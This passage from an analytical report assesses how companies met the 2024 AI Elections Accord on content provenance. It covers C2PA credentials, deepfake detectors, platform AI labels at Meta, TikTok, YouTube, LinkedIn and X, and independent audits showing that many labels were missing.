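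The paper offers a partial remedy for expiry. A trusted timestamp can keep a manifest valid after its certificate expires, and the signer can add one after signing if the certificate is still current. But C2PA only recommended including revocation information, so the weakness involving revocation remained.

The two sides also disagree about certification. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, the 2025 conformance programme checks that products create, sign and read manifests correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues counter that certification relies largely on companies' own reports, with no inspection of their source code. C2PA has published security requirements for products that create credentials, but the researchers found none for validators.

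The coalition made some changes before the study was published. C2PA (2026) announced that version 2.3, released in January, updated how validators check data and detect tampering. The researchers credit that version and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions, but they say that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns. In July, the coalition published guidance for organisations on choosing conforming tools and displaying credentials. As of late August, it had posted no direct reply to the study on its news page.

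Adobe's *Content Credentials SDK* (2026) lists five security updates that the company issued for the developer kit between 12 May and 25 August, but does not link them to the study.

### Detectors for unsigned media

Some signatories also worked on classifiers for unsigned media. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab had spent less than $20 on computing time to make realistic videos of a company executive speaking Spanish and Mandarin, showing how cheap fakes had become. By September 2024, the lab had trained models to detect AI-generated or manipulated media, but Microsoft gave no accuracy figures in its update.

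On the day of the accord, Microsoft also opened a web page where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves. By September, campaigns and election authorities could use it too. The page could help Microsoft respond to fakes on its own services, but only after someone else had spotted them. The update did not include the number of reports received.

McAfee launched its Deepfake Detector in August 2024. It ran in the browser and warned users when a video contained AI-generated audio. McAfee started with audio because its researchers had found that most deepfake videos used fake or altered audio to mislead viewers. The detector worked only on selected "AI PCs", so few voters could have used it before the US election. But it was a finished consumer product of a kind that clause 1a names, so the Brennan Center's "not applicable" rating for McAfee on the first commitment seems too cautious,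 especially compared with Arm's "met".

TrueMedia offered its deepfake detector for free, and Microsoft worked with it to reach governments, civil society groups and journalists. On 7 January 2025, TrueMedia announced that it would shut down the detector and make its technology open source. TrueMedia ceased operations a week later, according to the Brennan Center. The Center rated TrueMedia "partially met," but the rating does not measure the detector's accuracy. Open code lets other developers run and improve the detector, but they have to pay for the computing and retrain it as new generators appear. Journalists who had relied on the free service needed someone else to do that work.

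## Whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and X labelled marked content

Meta, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn introduced or extended AI labels around 2024. This work fell under the accord's third and fourth commitments rather than its first. But in an outside audit in March 2026, the best platforms labelled only two-thirds of the AI-made images and videos posted to them, and Instagram labelled one image in seven.

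### Meta's labels

Meta makes AI images and also runs the networks where people share them. According to its statement to the AI Elections Accord, it had put a visible "Imagined with AI" tag and an invisible watermark on photorealistic images from its Imagine generator since 2023. In February 2024, IPTC reported that these images also carried the IPTC Digital Source Type, a field in ordinary photo metadata that can identify a picture as made by AI. Meta was therefore already doing what it pledged in clause 1c when it signed the accord.

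In May 2024, Meta began labelling images from other companies' generators "Made with AI" when it found industry-standard signals in the file. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) reports that minimal edits, or even cropping in Photoshop, could trigger it. Meta's own case study, summarised in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, confirms that minor AI edits triggered the label. In July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that Meta conceded the old labels had not always matched people's expectations or given enough context.

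The metadata could correctly record that someone had used an AI tool, but viewers took "Made with AI" to mean that the whole picture was synthetic. The vaguer label "AI info" avoids that error. In September 2024, Meta moved the label into the post's menu if it detected that AI had edited the content rather than generated it. This was fairer to photographers, but it made the label less useful against election fakes. If someone used AI to add a stuffed ballot box to a real photograph of a polling station, viewers would have to open a menu to find the label.

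Meta could apply these labels automatically only to still images. For realistic video and audio, it relied on users to disclose that they had used AI. It had also required political advertisers to make similar disclosures since January 2024. Someone trying to deceive voters has no reason to disclose their use of AI, though an honest campaign might.

In October 2024, less than two weeks before the parliamentary vote in Iraqi Kurdistan, a media outlet affiliated with one of the main parties posted a two-minute audio clip on Facebook. In it, two politicians from the rival party appeared to discuss rigging the result. The outlet's page had about four million followers, and the post received about 200,000 views. Two users reported it, but Meta closed their reports without a review.

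Meta labelled some other copies of the clip as possibly "digitally created or altered to seem real". The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found reliable signs that the clip was digitally created and ordered Meta to label this post too. The Board's *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale* called the uneven treatment of identical audio "incoherent and unjustifiable" and noted that the labels were unavailable in Sorani Kurdish, the language of the post's caption.

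Meta said in its *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025) that it had left some copies of the clip unlabelled to avoid false positives. That concern is reasonable for posts that share a fake to debunk it, but this post presented the clip as a genuine recording. The Board ruled in June 2025, eight months after the election. Meta has since told its staff to extend a "high-risk" label to identical copies, except those that clearly condemn or debunk the fake.

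### How much election misinformation was AI-made

In December 2024, Meta's president of global affairs estimated in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation around that year's major elections. Clegg concluded that the feared wave of deepfakes had not arrived in any significant way.

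The figure is good evidence that AI fakes did not dominate the misinformation that Meta's fact-checkers found. It is much weaker evidence about how many fakes there were, because Meta flags more posts than the fact-checkers can review, and the figure leaves out everything they never rated. It covers 11 named elections, including those in the United States, India and the EU, but not Iraqi Kurdistan's, where Meta had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers. It also counts ratings rather than views, so a fake seen ten million times could count no more than one seen a hundred times.

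The estimate also does not show that Meta's labels worked. AI fakes may have been rare for other reasons, such as limits on what generators would make. Clegg reported that Imagine had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden in the month before the US election. He did not report what share of the AI content on Facebook and Instagram carried a label, which one would need to know to judge the labels.

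### TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn

On 9 May 2024, TikTok announced that it was starting to read Content Credentials on uploaded images and videos and to label AI-made ones automatically. In *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024), the company described itself as the first video-sharing platform to adopt the technology. It warned that automatic labels might increase only gradually, because few files carried the metadata yet. By September, it had also started attaching credentials to content on TikTok, a direct contribution under clause 1c, so that people could still check AI videos made there after downloading them.

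TikTok already required creators to label realistic AI content, and 37 million creators had used its labelling tool by May 2024. TikTok had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos by November 2025. C2PA (2026) put the total at over three billion pieces of content when TikTok joined the C2PA steering committee in July 2026. Both totals combine creators' own labels with those TikTok applied, and the company did not say how much AI content went unlabelled.

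Kuipers (2025) collected more than 12,000 TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos with AI-related hashtags for *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Creators had applied most of the TikTok labels, and very few seemed to come from the platform. Many TikTok videos that needed a label under the company's own rules had none. The sample cannot show how TikTok handled deceptive videos, because people who tag a video "#aiart" are not hiding its origin.

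By September 2024, YouTube also required creators to disclose realistic content that they had meaningfully altered or generated with AI. It then added a label to the video's description or, for election-related content, a more prominent one on the player. Putting the election label on the player was sensible, since few people open the description. Kuipers found that YouTube Shorts carried labels more often than TikTok did, but mostly in places where viewers were unlikely to see them. Some labels were on videos that did not meet YouTube's own criteria.

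LinkedIn put a small "Cr" icon on images and videos uploaded with C2PA metadata. Users could click it to see where the file came from, how it had changed and whether AI was involved. This gave viewers more information than the other 2024 labels, but the icon appeared only if the metadata survived until upload. "Cr" also means little to anyone who has not heard of Content Credentials.

### X after the accord

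X signed the accord but had already abandoned the standard that clause 1a names. The company, then called Twitter, was a member of C2PA until Elon Musk bought it. X did not contribute to the signatories' September 2024 update.

X began to do more in January 2026, when Musk announced a "Manipulated media" label for images. In February, an app researcher spotted a switch that would let users mark their own posts as "Made with AI", according to BuzzInContent (2026). By late March, X was also adding that label automatically to some pictures. Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts* (2026) describes a small test with images from generators that support C2PA and others that do not. X labelled some images and missed others, whether or not they carried C2PA metadata, so it seems to rely at least partly on some other signal. Users could not remove an automatic label.

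X also offers a tool for making fakes. Its built-in chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by altering photographs of women to make them appear undressed.

### What the outside tests found

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials naming OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it on eight major platforms with the default settings. Its article *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that only YouTube labelled the clip. The label, "Altered or synthetic content", was in the description and did not mention AI. All eight platforms stripped the credentials.

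TikTok and LinkedIn had both said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video, but in this case they failed to label a video with intact credentials. Meta had promised such labels only for images. One clip cannot show how often a platform fails. Google replied that adoption would take time. Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record.

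Later that month, Indicator published a much larger test, in which it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest, which never signed the accord, correctly labelled the highest share of images, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other companies' tools, although it had announced 17 months earlier that it could read other companies' credentials. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

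Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute these results and told Indicator that labelling was unfinished and would improve. Google and LinkedIn did not reply. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, offered a partial explanation, saying that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally and do not show it to users.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

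| Platform | Signed the accord | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | 67% |
| Pinterest | No | 67% |
| YouTube | Yes, through Google | About 50% |
| TikTok | Yes | About 33% |
| Instagram | Yes, through Meta | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every audited platform except Instagram had improved, partly because Google's generators were attaching C2PA metadata more consistently, so more content carried metadata the platforms could read. Neither audit covered X.

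These were fairly easy tests. Indicator knew that every file was AI-made, chose generators from companies that had promised to mark their output, and posted to platforms that had promised labels. Someone spreading an election fake could remove the metadata first or use a generator that adds none.

All three tests came after the accord lapsed, so they don't measure how often platforms labelled AI content during the 2024 elections. Indicator called its 2025 audit the first of its kind, which suggests that comparable tests from 2024 are rare, if any exist. None of the companies' September 2024 statements gives the share of AI uploads that a platform labelled, either.

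### Why platforms missed the marks

IPTC (2026) concluded from Indicator's March results that much of the failure came from a mismatch between the metadata that generators write and the metadata that platforms read. OpenAI and Google record that an image is AI-made inside a C2PA manifest. Meta uses the same vocabulary but puts it in ordinary photo metadata, outside any manifest. A platform that checks only one place will miss images correctly marked in the other.

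Even two C2PA manifests may differ. OpenAI and Google follow different versions of the specification, and Google's records are more complex. IPTC's account gives this pattern for three of the platforms:

| Platform | OpenAI content | Google content | Meta content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Labelled all | Labelled all | Missed |
| Pinterest | Labelled all | Missed | Labelled |
| Instagram | C2PA apparently not read | C2PA apparently not read | Labelled some |

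If Indicator used about equal numbers of files from the three companies, LinkedIn and Pinterest may have tied at 67% because each recognised two companies' marks and missed the third's. YouTube also labelled everything from OpenAI, but neither YouTube nor TikTok recognised the Meta images that Instagram had labelled.

Instagram's result is the hardest to excuse because Meta had promised in 2024 to use C2PA to label AI images and joined the coalition's steering committee that September. Eighteen months later, Instagram apparently did not read C2PA metadata, and Indicator found that Meta's own generator did not seem to add it. Instagram also missed some of Meta's own images even though it could read the metadata field Meta used, so a difference in formats cannot explain those misses.

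Labelling also depended on the device used for the upload, probably because some apps strip the metadata before the image reaches the platform. The same image could then get a label when posted from a laptop but not from a phone.

IPTC recommends that generators write the AI marker in both places. This would be an easy fix because both use the same vocabulary. It would not help with files that have lost all their metadata, and it would not make platforms display what they read. California's law will require large platforms to do that only from 2027.

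The Oversight Board reached a similar view of Meta in March 2026, after reviewing a fake video of war damage in the Israeli city of Haifa. A Facebook page posing as a news source had posted the video in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. Six users reported it, and Meta's software sent it to fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. It received more than 700,000 views without a label. The Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) found that self-disclosure and occasional review by Meta's policy staff could not cope with the volume of AI video. The Board urged Meta to attach Content Credentials and invisible watermarks to its own AI output, and to show users the credentials whenever they were available.

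### Meta's and TikTok's watermarks and detectors

Meta had also worked for years on watermarks, which avoid the mismatch between metadata fields, and shared much of that work. In December 2024, the last month of the accord's term, it released Video Seal, an open-source watermark for video. According to The Express Tribune's *Meta unveils tool to watermark AI-generated videos* (2024), Meta also reissued its Audio Seal and Watermark Anything tools under a permissive licence. The tools are now part of the Meta Seal suite, which includes watermarks that developers can add to the finished output of any model. These releases are a solid contribution under clauses 1a and 1b.

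TikTok announced its own invisible watermark in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (November 2025). It planned to add the watermark to videos made with its AI tools and to uploads that arrived with Content Credentials. TikTok could then recognise a video even if someone downloaded it, removed its metadata and posted it on TikTok again. But only TikTok could read the watermark, so Instagram and X could not use it to identify videos reposted there.

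TikTok and Meta both opened public detectors in the summer of 2026. TikTok's detector checks images and videos for C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks from the AI tools of its parent company, ByteDance, including the video editor CapCut. Meta's detector checks for Content Seal, the watermark in images from its new Muse Image model, and also accepts video and audio. EBU Spotlight noted that Meta's detector can check a public web address as well as an uploaded file.

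Meta promised that Content Seal would survive "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted", according to OODA Loop's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video created*. Reuters tested the cropping claim in July with 40 Muse Image pictures, in a report carried by GDN Online. The detector recognised all 40 originals, but missed 22 (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Because the sample was small, the true miss rate for similar crops could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%.

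Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. The crops were large, so the result does not show how well the watermark survives lighter ones. But people often crop a picture to one face or one sign before sharing it, and Meta had listed cropping among the changes its watermark would withstand.

Meta does not use SynthID, so someone checking a suspicious clip may have to try its detector and TikTok's as well as Google's.
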